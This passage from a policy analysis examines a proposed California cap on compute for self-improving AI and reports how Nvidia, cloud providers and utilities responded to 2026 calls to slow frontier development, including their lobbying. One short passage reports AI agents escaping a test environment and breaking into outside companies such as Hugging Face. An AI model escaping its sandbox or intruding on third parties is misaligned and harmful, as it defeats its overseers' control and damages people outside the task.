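News reports differ on what the bill would restrict. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving AI companies may devote to recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build more capable AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. Data Governance Signal describes a cap on the compute developers use to build more capable systems, and says the office could also require them to devote a minimum share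 of compute to reducing risks.

A limit on a share of compute would be an allocation limit, so developers could keep expanding. A limit on an amount would work more like the growth cap in the example, except that officials could change it four times a year. Volume sellers should care a great deal which kind the law uses. They may also object to the quarterly changes, because a developer ordering chips for 2029 would not know how many it could use for research. However, the bill requires the office to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before it acts.

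The bill is part of a package that would also establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Under the moratorium, companies could still build data centers and fill them with customers' work.

### What share prices after the midterms can show

Share prices are another way to estimate what limits would cost, since investors lose money if they guess wrong. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315 on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). They also worried about financing and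 the returns on AI spending.

The fall shows that investors took AI companies' risks seriously that week and that some counted politics among those risks, but not how much of the loss the election caused. The other two worries could have lowered the same shares, and the figures imply that the index was already about 7% below its record before 5 November.

Even a fall caused only by the election would be hard to interpret, because a share price reflects both how likely investors think a limit is and how much they think it would cost the company. A 4% drop could mean that investors see a new 10% chance of a limit that would destroy 40% of the company's value, or a new 40% chance of one that would destroy 10%.

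The policy investors feared was also different from a growth cap. A pause in data center construction would prevent companies from adding capacity for customers as well as for training, while a growth cap would leave them free to build for customers. We therefore cannot infer what investors would think of a growth cap from their fear of a pause.

Comparing companies would be more informative than using an index. If investors mainly feared a construction pause, owners of finished data centers should lose less value than companies that sell chips for new ones, because a shortage would let the owners charge higher rents. If investors feared that AI would not earn enough, both groups should lose value. A researcher would also need a day when a limit was the only important news.

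Anthropic's shares are a small example in the other direction. They were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the delay in pretraining, according to Parekh. Investors evidently did not expect these measures to harm Anthropic much. However, the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before and may have been recovering anyway. Anthropic is also a developer, so its gain doesn't show how a mandatory growth cap would affect Nvidia or Oracle.

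### Expected stances

The table below lists what each firm would probably do, inferred from these estimates and from the firm's contracts, investments and past behavior. Confidence levels are in brackets. High confidence means the firm would lose or be unaffected under nearly any plausible assumptions, or has already fought a similar limit. Low confidence means a reasonable change in the assumptions could reverse the entry.

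| Firm | Growth cap | Total compute cap | Allocation limit | National construction moratorium | Export limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Oppose (high) | Oppose (high) | Neutral or mildly opposed (low) | Oppose (high) | Oppose (high) |
| TSMC | Mildly oppose (medium) | Oppose (high) | Neutral (medium) | Oppose (medium) | Neutral while other buyers are waiting (medium) |
| Memory makers | Oppose (medium) | Oppose (high) | Neutral (low) | Oppose (medium) | Neutral while other buyers are waiting (medium) |
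| Oracle, CoreWeave | Oppose (medium) | Oppose (medium) | Mildly oppose (low) | Oppose (high) | Oppose limits on their sites abroad (medium) |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Mildly oppose (low) | Oppose (medium) | Could go either way (low) | Oppose (high) | Oppose limits on their sites abroad, accept limits on sales to China (medium) |
| Google | Could go either way (low) | Oppose (medium) | Could go either way (low) | Oppose (medium) | Oppose limits on its sites abroad (low) |
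| Regulated utilities | Neutral (medium) | Mildly oppose (medium) | Neutral (high) | Oppose a long one, accept a short one (medium) | Neutral (high) |
| Independent power producers | Mildly oppose (low) | Oppose (medium) | Neutral (medium) | Oppose (medium) | Neutral (medium) |

Nvidia would very likely oppose a growth cap. In the original example, it would lose about a fifth of its second-year sales even if other uses made up for half the lost training demand, and it has campaigned against export limits that probably cost it less. It would lose nothing if other uses made up for all of that demand, but its executives could hardly count on that. TSMC's opposition would probably be milder because it has a waiting list of customers, while memory makers could lose the high prices that the current shortage lets them charge.

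The prediction for Oracle and CoreWeave is less certain. They can rent spare training capacity to customers for inference, but they depend on developers that have promised to buy far more capacity in the next few years. Oracle is the most exposed to an allocation limit because it relies so heavily on one of those developers, OpenAI.

Cloud providers would probably oppose a total compute cap, but scarcity could offset some of their loss by raising rents. In the example, the cap leaves 225 units in use instead of 500. If each unit earned about 2.2 times as much, providers would collect the same total rent while paying for far fewer machines. A provider with existing capacity and short contracts might therefore do well. A provider that had promised capacity at a fixed price but had not yet built it would do badly. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon all have large commitments of this kind.

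Google's position is the hardest to predict because its interests as a developer and a supplier conflict. It would probably depend on the cap's formula. Google would get a generous allowance if the base year were one in which it trained unusually large models, but it could oppose a cap that counted its training and exempted smaller competitors.

Most utilities could probably ignore a growth cap, because they could keep adding to their rate base. The exception is a utility building for a single training campus.

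The way a law allocates permits could also change the entries for total compute caps. If the government gave free operating permits to the owners of existing data centers, they would collect the scarcity rent and might support the cap. If it auctioned the permits, they would have to pay to run machines they already owned, and could strongly oppose even a mild cap.

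## How these firms answered the 2026 calls to slow frontier development

Most of those stances are predictions about rules that do not exist yet. The closest thing to a test came in the summer and fall of 2026, when leaders of several frontier developers called for slower progress. Slower progress could mean much less business for their suppliers, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly disagreed with those leaders. Cloud providers' positions are harder to establish.

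### The July letter and Amodei's September call

On 4 June Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models.

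A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were concerned that no company could realistically slow down alone and that companies had no means of slowing down together.

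The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

The signers disagreed about what should come next, so signing the letter did not imply support for a compute cap. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

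Sam Altman told reporters the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording.

On 12 September Amodei went further and said the industry must slow the rate at which models improve. Altman took the same position within hours, and Elon Musk agreed, according to *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

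### Huang's statements from March to July

Huang had been arguing with Amodei since at least June 2025, when he spoke at a Paris trade show. According to Nolan (2025), he disputed Amodei's forecast that AI could soon replace half of entry-level office jobs and questioned limiting AI development to a few companies. Nobody was then making an organized effort to get Nvidia's customers to slow down, so his views are older than the 2026 proposals.

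In March 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said of AI, "Warning is good, scaring is less good." He was answering a question about how Anthropic could have better handled its contract negotiations with the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026), though news reports have linked the remark to the debate about slowing AI. He was giving advice about how to talk about AI, and he praised the desire to warn people.

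In a July interview at the opening of a Texas factory that builds systems for Nvidia, the company's chief executive called predictions of human extinction "complete nonsense" and urged officials to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*. When asked, he said he feared the administration would overcorrect. That fear was reasonable, since officials had already made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of another, Nolan reports.

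On 24 July Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. About 25 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it.

The companies argued that open models give startups and universities access to AI, keep a few firms from controlling it, and let more researchers find and fix security flaws. They warned against "premature restrictions" and defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, as a long-standing research technique.

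The open-weights letter was about who may use models, and it took no position on how fast developers should improve them. Meta signed it, and four days later Meta's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier". One can hold both views, although open models would make a slowdown harder to enforce, because anyone with enough chips can further train a model once its developer has published the weights.

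Nvidia has a commercial reason to favor open models. A customer can run one on any suitable machine, and companies that cannot afford to train a frontier model may buy chips to adapt an open one. In Stigler's terms, free models are a complement to chips. Microsoft can rent out machines for the same purpose, but it also owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models compete with the free ones, so its signature is harder to explain by commercial interest alone.

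### Ten days in September

Huang spoke at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. While Huang was on stage, President Trump phoned him and called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Trump added that opposition to AI helped people who did not want America to succeed, possibly including China. Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir."

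PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump he agrees* presents Huang's reply to Trump as his answer to calls for a slowdown. In Stanciuc's fuller account, the reply follows Trump's remark about people who want America to fail. The word "that" in Huang's response could therefore refer to several things, which makes the reply poor evidence of his position on the pace of AI development.

Huang clearly welcomed Trump's message, but reports also differ on whether he accepted the word "hoax". Wallstreetcn reports that after the call he praised Trump for seeing through the hoax, while Dina (2026) writes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that he did not adopt the word. PC Gamer quotes him as telling Trump, "you saw through all of that."

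At the same September summit, Huang said that companies should slow down if they feel out of control, though Dina's headline gives a different date. Both available accounts paraphrase the remark. Stanciuc writes that such companies should "pace themselves", and Dina writes that they should "pause or pace their work".

Four days later, CBS News released part of an interview with Huang. The interviewer asked whether AI progress should slow and whether a slowdown might hurt America's position against China. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he answered, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He added that Nvidia would never ship a product that was unsafe or not ready. He also put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero.

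Dina sees the CBS answer as the opposite of the summit remark. The two are compatible if Huang meant that only a company in trouble should slow down. That reading also fits his longest answer on the subject, given to the journalist Ezra Klein in a podcast published on 23 September. His remedy for experiments that nobody can contain was "we have to shut the labs down" (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

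Many opponents of a slowdown argue that China would not join it. An international agreement would remove that objection, and "Pacing the Frontier" calls for work toward one. Taken literally, Huang's words "irrespective of anybody else" mean that his position would stay the same even if China agreed to slow down.

In mid-October, after Nvidia's shares had fallen in seven of eight trading sessions, Huang told investors that the turmoil would pass and that AI would transform every industry, according to The Straits Times' *'All of this is going to pass'* (2026). His remarks concerned the market and did not set out a new position on pacing.

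### Is catastrophe improbable?

Huang's main argument is that predictions of catastrophe have no scientific basis. At the summit, according to Wallstreetcn, he listed earlier predictions that he considers wrong: that AI would replace radiologists within five years, write 90% of code within six to twelve months, and eliminate half of entry-level jobs within six to nine months. He also cited claims that the older models GPT-2 and Llama 3 were too dangerous to release.

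This is fair criticism of people who gave confident dates, but the prediction about code was less wrong than he suggests. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, Axios reports. The forecasters seem to have been early but roughly right about the direction, at least at one leading developer.

Failed predictions about jobs are also weak evidence about the chance of a disaster. Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the chance of societal destruction at 10%. Huang called such statements irresponsible and pointed to Hinton's mistaken advice to stop training radiologists. A listener who halved Hinton's estimate because of that mistake would still be left with 5%, which is a very large risk. To get to zero, Huang would need positive evidence that AI is safe.

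Huang did take some of Amodei's concerns seriously. He said the safety part of Amodei's September essay deserved attention, and objected to its forecasts.

### Safety through engineering

Huang treats the Hugging Face break-in as a set of engineering problems. In his view, testers have to isolate AI agents properly, and developers have to teach the agents which ways of reaching a goal are off limits. He takes a similar view of recursive self-improvement, which he describes as a combination of sensible techniques such as reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data. He argues that a company can use these techniques internally as long as it tests the product before releasing it.

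Testing before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release. "Pacing the Frontier" also warns that AI systems inside companies might design their successors faster than people can understand them.

Huang's remark about shutting labs down covers that case, so his disagreement with the developers is about whether they can contain their systems while working at full speed. He seems to think they can. OpenAI acknowledged in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed indefinitely, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI knows more than Nvidia about how its own models behave in testing, so its admission deserves considerable weight.

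Huang told Klein that nobody is pushing developers to ship untested products. But Axios describes competition among them as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all of them might prefer to slow down together.

Suppose two developers could each spend six months improving containment. If both do the work, or neither does, each earns $50 billion. If only one does, it earns $30 billion and its rival earns $70 billion. Each company therefore earns $20 billion more by skipping the work, whatever the other does. Huang is right that nobody forces them to skip it, but both probably will unless something changes the payoffs.

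He suggested to Klein that the law could get both companies to do the work, because companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. If skipping the work created a 25% chance of paying $100 billion in damages, it would cost a company $25 billion on average, and both would do the work. The argument is weaker for the disasters that worry the developers most, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a court may not be able to undo the harm.

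Altman said in July that developers might have to slow down "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. Better containment at OpenAI would not by itself give hospitals or banks that time, because they would still have to defend themselves against people who misuse the models.

### Do developers want favorable rules?

According to Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, Huang has suggested that some companies want regulation that helps them, and that alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks is also a sales pitch. He told Klein that he had never before heard of company heads wanting exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules in order to slow down.

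The list of signers is consistent with his suspicion. Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead the market, employed 76% of the people who signed on the first day. Google, which has far more employees than either, employed 17%. A slowdown could protect the two leaders from competitors, as the growth cap in the earlier example did.

The same figures fit a more charitable explanation. People who work on the most advanced models are most likely to see worrying behavior first. Many signers were researchers and engineers with no say in company strategy, although those who own shares would still gain if their employer did. The request gave no company an obvious advantage, because it did not specify a base year, a threshold or any other detail that determines which companies benefit from a cap. If the developers later lobby for a formula that favors themselves, Huang's case will be stronger.

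His argument about motives applies to Nvidia too. He told Klein that alarmism was hurting the industry, including its local support, and Nvidia cannot sell chips for data centers that towns refuse to allow.

### Cloud providers, other chipmakers and utilities

Large companies such as Google don't necessarily hold a single view. Several leaders of Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds models, signed the July letter. A security executive at Google Cloud also signed, but an individual signature does not commit the cloud business, which has promised large amounts of capacity to Anthropic.

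The July list also included at least one employee each from Microsoft and Amazon, but this is not evidence of either company's position. Microsoft signed the open-weights letter as a company, which aligns it with Nvidia on the question of restricting open models but leaves its view of pacing unclear.

Musk has mixed incentives because his company SpaceX both trains Grok and rents machines to Anthropic, under a contract that Anthropic can leave at short notice. He could lose a lot if Anthropic needed less compute. As a developer, he might like his competitors to slow down, though a growth cap would make it harder for Grok to catch up. He agreed with Amodei on pacing, which is evidence that selling compute does not always lead an owner to oppose it. But he committed himself only to the general idea, which won't affect his business until someone writes a rule.

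TSMC's October reply to worried investors dealt only with demand for chips, so it was neither support for pacing nor opposition to it.

The evidence is too thin to say where AMD, Oracle, CoreWeave or the utilities' trade associations stand. Their absence from "Pacing the Frontier" means little, because its organizers wrote it for employees of frontier AI companies. In their July statements, the utilities welcomed data centers but did not discuss how quickly models should improve.

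Some of these firms have good reasons to keep quiet, whatever they think. OpenAI accounts for nearly half of Oracle's backlog, so Oracle would contradict its most important customer by attacking pacing. Nvidia can disagree with OpenAI and Anthropic more safely, because both need its chips and other buyers are waiting. Even so, Huang named neither company in his July interview, and Axios notes that Nvidia is a major partner and supplier to both.

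Olson's theory gives another reason a seller might stay silent. If Nvidia has the most to lose and is already arguing against a slowdown, smaller sellers can benefit from its effort without spending anything. The theory can therefore explain both why a seller speaks up and why it stays silent, which limits what anyone can learn from silence.

### How well Nvidia fits the theory

A stricter test is whether Huang's position on each measure matches that measure's effect on chip sales. The last column of this table is an estimate because he has not discussed the measures in these terms.

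| Measure | Huang's position | Probable effect on Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Outside safety auditors | Supports | Little |
| Much more testing before release | Expects it and approves | Could raise them |
| Freedom to release open-weight models | Supports | Could raise them |
| A developer that feels out of control slows down | Supports | Could lower them a little |
| Closing labs that cannot contain their experiments | Supports | Would lower them a lot |
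| Slower progress across the industry | Opposes | Could lower them a lot |

Five of the six rows fit, and closing labs is the exception. But Huang seems to believe that developers can contain their experiments, so he probably does not expect any lab to have to close, which would make the measure easy for him to support.

Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI developers put 80% into capability. He expects developers to reverse that balance, and said the compute they use for evaluation could grow tenfold.

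Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 for evaluation. Increasing that number tenfold would require another 45,000. If the developer buys them, Nvidia gains a large order and capabilities work continues at full speed. If it takes them from capabilities work instead, Nvidia sells nothing extra and the developer's progress may slow considerably. The second choice resembles a self-imposed allocation limit. Huang's forecast is compatible with both, but Nvidia would prefer the first because it sells chips.

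The match between Huang's positions and Nvidia's interests does not prove that sales determine his views. Someone who sincerely believed that AI was safe and useful would take most of the same positions, and Huang has held similar views since at least 2025. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on AI, so many investors outside this small, organized industry would also lose from a slowdown.

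Huang's statements also don't show that he opposes a specific growth cap. At the growth rates Epoch AI estimates, capping growth at 50% would slow developers sharply, and Huang could hardly support that if he wants America to go "as fast as we can". A cap that allowed fivefold growth might restrict almost nobody, and Nvidia might not fight it. Huang has not said how much Nvidia would spend to defeat either cap, or whether it would accept one in exchange for something else.

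The developers' support for pacing is just as vague. The July signers asked for tools, and Amodei's later program relies on waiting periods, testing and audits. A developer that signed the letter could still oppose a growth cap, especially one whose formula favored its rivals.

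## How the firms influence policy, and how much it has changed

A company's opposition to a limit matters only if it changes what officials do. Chip designers, cloud providers and utilities can influence officials in several ways. Registered lobbying is the best documented of these, but probably not the most important.

### Registered lobbying

American companies report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Nvidia reported $3.46 million in its own filings for the first nine months of 2025, according to the filings tracker Legis1, and $1.46 million for the fourth quarter, according to the data firm Quiver Quantitative. Amazon spent $17.89 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

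The table compares these totals with figures from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

| Firm | Period | Federal lobbying | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | All of 2025 | $4.9 million | $1.2 million |
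| Nvidia | Second quarter of 2026 | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| Oracle | Second quarter of 2026 | About $2 million | About $2 million |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2025 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Microsoft | First half of 2026 | About $5 million | About $2.5 million |
| Amazon | All of 2025 | $17.9 million | $4.5 million |
| Amazon | First quarter of 2026 | $4.4 million | $4.4 million |

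Lobbying spending has risen over the longer term. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $37 million between the start of 2024 and September 2026, roughly half of it in the last nine months, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but The Next Web's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. The higher total probably includes payments to outside lobbying firms, which file their own reports.

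These are small sums for such companies. At its latest rate of operating income, Nvidia takes about eight minutes to earn what it spent on lobbying in 2025. It could easily pay for a campaign ten times as large if a growth cap came close to passing, so its present spending is weak evidence of what it would do then.

The totals are also a poor measure of opposition to AI limits, because a company reports one amount for everything in a filing. Amazon's filing for early 2026 covered drones, air cargo, job training and cloud computing, among other subjects (Quiver Quantitative, 2026). Nvidia's filings focus more on chips and export controls, but they also cover quantum computing, energy and workforce policy.

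Some websites estimate lobbying spending per issue by dividing each filing's total evenly among the issues it lists. If a $4.4 million filing lists 20 issues, this method assigns $220,000 to each, although the company may have spent $2 million on one and almost nothing on another. The totals also do not show which side a company took. In 2025 Microsoft opposed the diffusion rule's caps and supported the GAIN AI Act, and any lobbying it did on the two would appear in the same annual total.

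Federal totals leave out lobbying in the states, where officials decide most questions about data centers and electricity. Amazon's entry in Wisconsin's lobbying register, *Amazon.com Services LLC*, lists a bill on tax financing for districts with data centers and reports $30,000 of spending in the first half of 2025. A shareholder resolution published by ICCR, an investor coalition, asked Nvidia to disclose more about its lobbying and noted that Amazon already gives shareholders full reports on its state lobbying.

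### Trade associations and elections

A trade association can argue for a policy without any one member having to defend it in public. The utilities' association, the Edison Electric Institute, deals with federal and state legislators and regulators on its members' behalf, according to its *2022 Lobbying, Advocacy, and Other Expenditures*. It spends millions of dollars on federal lobbying, but the main subjects are cybersecurity, federal budgets and infrastructure, according to congress.wiki's *Edison Electric Institute*. That spending may have very little to do with AI.

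A trade association is less useful when its members disagree. For example, one that represented both Microsoft and Nvidia would have had trouble taking a position on the GAIN AI Act.

Barnett cites Leading the Future as an example of AI companies' resistance to regulation. It is a super PAC, a political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its best-known early backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An investor and an AI developer's executive have different interests from companies that sell chips or electricity, so their donations are not evidence of what those companies want.

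Amazon's *2025 Political Engagement Statement* reports that the company made no federal contributions in 2025 to parties or to "527 organizations", a category that includes super PACs, and no independent campaign expenditures. This does not cover executives' personal donations. It is unclear whether Nvidia, Oracle or any utility has funded an AI super PAC.

### Access to the president

Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes technology companies courting the second Trump administration with record spending, White House visits and flattery. Huang has had unusual access. He sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers and joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, according to crypto.news' *Nvidia CEO declines Senate testimony*.

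Senator Warren listed other contacts in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (June 2026). According to the statement, Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Huang donated toward the president's new ballroom. Huang also had a private dinner with Republican senators after declining to testify before the committee that month. Warren suspects that the gifts bought policy. These contacts show that Huang could put his case directly to the people deciding on chip exports, which few opponents of those exports could do, but not that Trump would have decided differently without them.

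Huang's brief absence from Nvidia in November 2026 suggests another source of influence. Dotson (2026) reports in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* that Nvidia's shares fell by almost a third during the scandal that led him to resign, then rose about 29% when the board reinstated him. The board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government.

Trump administration officials spent a weekend working on Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's CEO and offered the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Officials said the president acted out of concern for the economy. An administration this worried about one company's leadership would consider how a growth cap might affect the stock market even without lobbying.

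### Factories, foreign governments and utility cases

Promises of domestic investment give politicians a local reason to care about a company. TSMC's planned $265 billion of plants in Arizona would bring construction and factory jobs to the state, and Arizona's members of Congress would hear complaints about any policy that put those jobs at risk.

Foreign governments that want chips can reinforce a seller's case, as Poland did when it objected to how the diffusion rule classified it. Their complaints reach diplomats who might ignore a company's lobbyist. Most of these governments would have less reason to object to a growth cap on American developers, although they might if it delayed a data center they hoped to host.

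Utilities often pursue their goals through formal cases before state commissions. The utility files evidence for a new power line or tariff, customers and other groups can challenge it, and the commissioners rule. The utility has an advantage that lobbying totals do not measure, because it knows its own network and costs better than anyone else involved. It can still lose, as Duke Energy did when North Carolina refused its gas turbine.

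### Did the lobbying change anything?

Judging a company's influence requires comparing what officials did with what they would probably have done anyway. One can start by comparing the policy before and after the company lobbied, then check whether anything else changed at the same time, such as a new president or a scandal. A fair count also includes the company's defeats, because a list of only successes makes any lobbyist look powerful.

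Opponents of legislation can easily appear successful without having any influence. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, according to a count cited by the Project On Government Oversight. Brown reported in December 2025 that none of that year's proposals to regulate AI's effects on industries had become law. If nine in ten bills fail regardless of what a company does, a company that opposes ten bills can expect nine of them to fail anyway.

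Lobbying spending is no better a guide to influence, because companies lobby harder when they are in trouble. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent 61% more on lobbying than a year earlier, while Nvidia was heading for a worse result in Congress than in 2025.

The companies' arguments against the diffusion rule failed under Biden and succeeded under Trump, so the election explains the result better than the lobbying does. The companies may still have influenced the timing.

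**The 2026 defense bill.** Nvidia lobbied against chip limits in two successive defense bills, and Trump backed Huang both times. Negotiators dropped the limits in 2025 but kept them in 2026. The main difference in 2026 was the smuggling allegations, which suggests that lobbying and a friendly president are not enough to defeat the limits once senators of both parties see a security threat. Some senators had doubts even in 2025. Brown reports that Republican Senator John Kennedy skipped that December's meeting with Huang because he did not consider him "an objective, credible source" on selling chips to China.

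New York's pause was a setback for any utility that had hoped to build for new data centers, but it is weak evidence about utilities' influence unless they tried to prevent it.

None of this would reveal limits that officials never proposed because they expected industry opposition. The leading proposals of November 2026 all omitted a cap on total compute, the limit that would cost suppliers the most. Their supporters may have feared the industry's reaction or simply thought such a cap unnecessary.

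### Who pushes the other way

Developers that want rules now have lobbying budgets too. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, over 50% more than Nvidia, according to The Next Web. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", since Anthropic supports legislation.

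But as with Amazon, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of its lobbying total went toward rules on the pace of AI. According to Digi.no's summary, the leading AI companies are also lobbying to limit regulation. The rules Amodei favors would not affect most of the compute business.

Security officials and their allies in Congress have been the most effective opponents of chip sales. Opposition can also come from inside the administration. Jensen Huang's resignation followed a memo by Secretary of State Marco Rubio that presented a CIA report on Huang in stronger terms than the report itself used, according to Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026).

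These people would not necessarily all support a growth cap. At the December hearing, Senator Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve its records and asked whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight". He also said that losing the AI race, or sitting it out, was "not an option", according to Hendrix's transcript. A senator with those views could vote to stop Nvidia's sales to China and then help Nvidia defeat a cap on American training. Warren is more likely to support a cap. She told the same hearing that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress, which her party will control.

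Voters' worries also lead them to favor different policies. Someone angry about electricity bills may want fewer data centers, or may be satisfied if the data centers pay their full costs. A growth cap would do little for that voter if developers used the same buildings for inference. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI might prefer the cap, since slower training could delay the models that would do that job. Because the complaints are so varied, it is harder for the industry to settle them all with one concession.

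Disagreements among the sellers also limit their influence. Nvidia and Microsoft have already taken opposite sides on exports, and a growth cap could divide them again if its formula helped Microsoft's own models. Limits on total compute or construction would probably unite more of the sellers, because most would have less to sell.

### Is this influence reversible?

Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to undo. He classes "AI company influence" as reversible, but considers continued progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget a better method. He still expects company influence to do damage while it lasts by increasing society's dependence on AI and making governments less willing to accept international inspections.

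He mainly discusses developers, whose leaders he expects to believe in advanced AI and to profit from it. Nvidia's experience suggests that a chip designer's influence can also be reversed. Within a year, the company went from victory in Congress to the verge of defeat, though its business changed little.

The classification fits less well for suppliers whose assets last for decades. Suppose a cloud provider and a utility both invest in 2027, the first in chips that last five years and the second in power lines that customers pay off over 40. By 2037 the chips are worthless and the provider has no reason to defend that investment, though it may have bought newer ones. The utility has yet to recover three-quarters of what it spent on the lines, and a new governor or a scandal would not change that.

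This problem fits better under "societal dependence and public support", a category that Barnett rates in his paper as difficult to reverse. He includes large investments that assume AI will keep improving, such as the current construction of data centers. Power lines and chip plants built on the same assumption also belong in this category.

The distinction matters less for a growth cap than for stricter limits. A utility with 30 years left on its lines needs customers for its electricity, but it does not need training compute to rise each year. Its long-lived assets would make it a lasting opponent of shutting down data centers, and perhaps of a tight cap on total compute. TSMC is closer to the problem Barnett describes because it builds plants specifically for growth, but it can reduce that exposure within several years by building fewer.

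### What might soften opposition

**Exempting inference.** Barnett recommends letting people keep running existing models, partly because this makes restraint politically easier. In the earlier example with 100 units of compute, customers bought 175 new units in the second year when the growth cap covered only training and 75 when it covered all compute, so sellers sold 100 more units with the exemption.

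Exempting inference from the cap would weaken control. Developers can improve some models' performance by running them for longer, and can use models to do AI research, so exempt inference might produce the progress the cap was meant to slow. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to distinguish training from inference without seeing everything a customer does. Barnett warns that if governments did not trust this monitoring, they might have to switch chips off, and suppliers would then lose the business the exemption protected. He also thinks the exemption would have to end, or at least come with close monitoring, once somebody had trained a catastrophically dangerous model.

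Three years' notice of a cap would let TSMC finish the plants it had started and postpone others, and would let cloud providers sign fewer leases. But if training compute tripled every year before the cap took effect, it would be 27 times as large by then. Companies would also have three more years to lobby for repeal.

Advance notice could even speed up the growth it is meant to prepare for. A developer whose allowance depended on its training in the last year before the cap would want to train as much as possible that year. Lawmakers could avoid this by choosing a base year that had already passed, but companies could still stockpile chips, as Barnett expects some governments to do if they see a ban coming.

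Compensation would give a plant's owner much less reason to fight a limit. In the earlier example, a limit that arrived just after a $10 billion plant opened cost the owner $12 billion. If the government repaid the construction cost, the owner would lose only $2 billion, the same as if it had never built the plant.

Taxpayers would have to pay the $10 billion, and the owner might build more than it needed if it expected the government to cover its mistakes. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by paying only for projects already under way when they announced the cap. Regulators can compensate utilities in a similar way by letting them keep charging customers for idle equipment, but this would add to bills that voters already resent.

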